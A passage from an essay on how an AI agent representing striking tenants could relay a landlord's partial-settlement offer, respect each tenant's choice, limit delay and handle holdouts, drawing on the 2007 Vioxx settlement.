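7. Keep a record. Besides its records on each member, the agent saves each offer, what it told each group and how each vote came out, so that an auditor whom both groups trust can check them.

The agent should also explain what the offer would do to the strike. If the average rent is $1,500 a month, the 3,000 strikers are withholding $4.5 million a month. Without the 1,800, that falls to $1.8 million. The landlord's offer would cost him $360,000, which is enough to pay all 3,000 tenants $120 each. The agent can list an equal split as one possible reply, but it shouldn't campaign for it, since the 1,800 would each get $80 less.

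The landlord made his offer because 3,000 tenants took a risk together, so the 1,200 he left out helped to win money that they won't receive. That is a good reason for the 1,800 who would be paid to demand something for everybody. But a tenant who can't pay for food this week also has a good reason to accept, and she may never have promised to hold out for other people's refunds. An agent can put both arguments to her, but it shouldn't decide the matter for her by making it hard to leave.

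Leaving can still put others in danger. Many of the 1,200 may have agreed to strike only if thousands of others did. They need to know at once that this is no longer true, so they can pay their rent before the landlord goes to court. The tenants could agree in advance that anyone who leaves will give three days' notice. Because that notice would run past Friday, the landlord would have to extend his deadline or accept that few people could take his offer without breaking their word.

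### Delay and holdouts

This procedure is slower than letting the agent decide. The agent can deliver an offer in minutes, but people need time to read it, talk to their neighbors and perhaps see a lawyer. A landlord could exploit this by making a new offer every week to keep them arguing. To limit the delay, the agent could publish every offer but hold a vote only if the committee or 100 members asked for one. The tenants could also let the agent accept, without a vote, any deal that gave every member a full refund and required nothing else from them. Some delay would remain, and the tenants could lose a good offer that had a real deadline.

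Requiring everyone's consent can also make a deal almost impossible. If each of 3,000 tenants independently had a 99.9% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The procedure therefore lets each tenant refuse for herself without stopping the others. But a landlord who pays for a settlement wants the dispute to end, so he may insist that 95% of the tenants accept. In that case, 151 refusals would block the deal.

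In 2007, the drug company Merck offered $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over its painkiller Vioxx, on the condition that at least 85% of eligible claimants took part. Lawyers who joined had to recommend the settlement to all their eligible clients and, where ethics rules allowed, stop representing those who refused. Most claimants accepted, but a sick person who expected to lose her lawyer may not have felt free to say no. The tenants' agent should keep helping people who refuse, at least until they find someone else to represent them.

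The tenants could better discourage holdouts by asking for a published schedule that ties payments to each person's losses, with a promise that nobody who settles later will get more for the same loss. A tenant who only wants extra money would then have no reason to wait. One whose child is ill from mold may still refuse, since $200 is far less than her loss. With an 85% requirement, 450 of the 3,000 tenants could refuse without ending the deal for everyone else. If more refuse, the offer probably leaves out something that many of them need.
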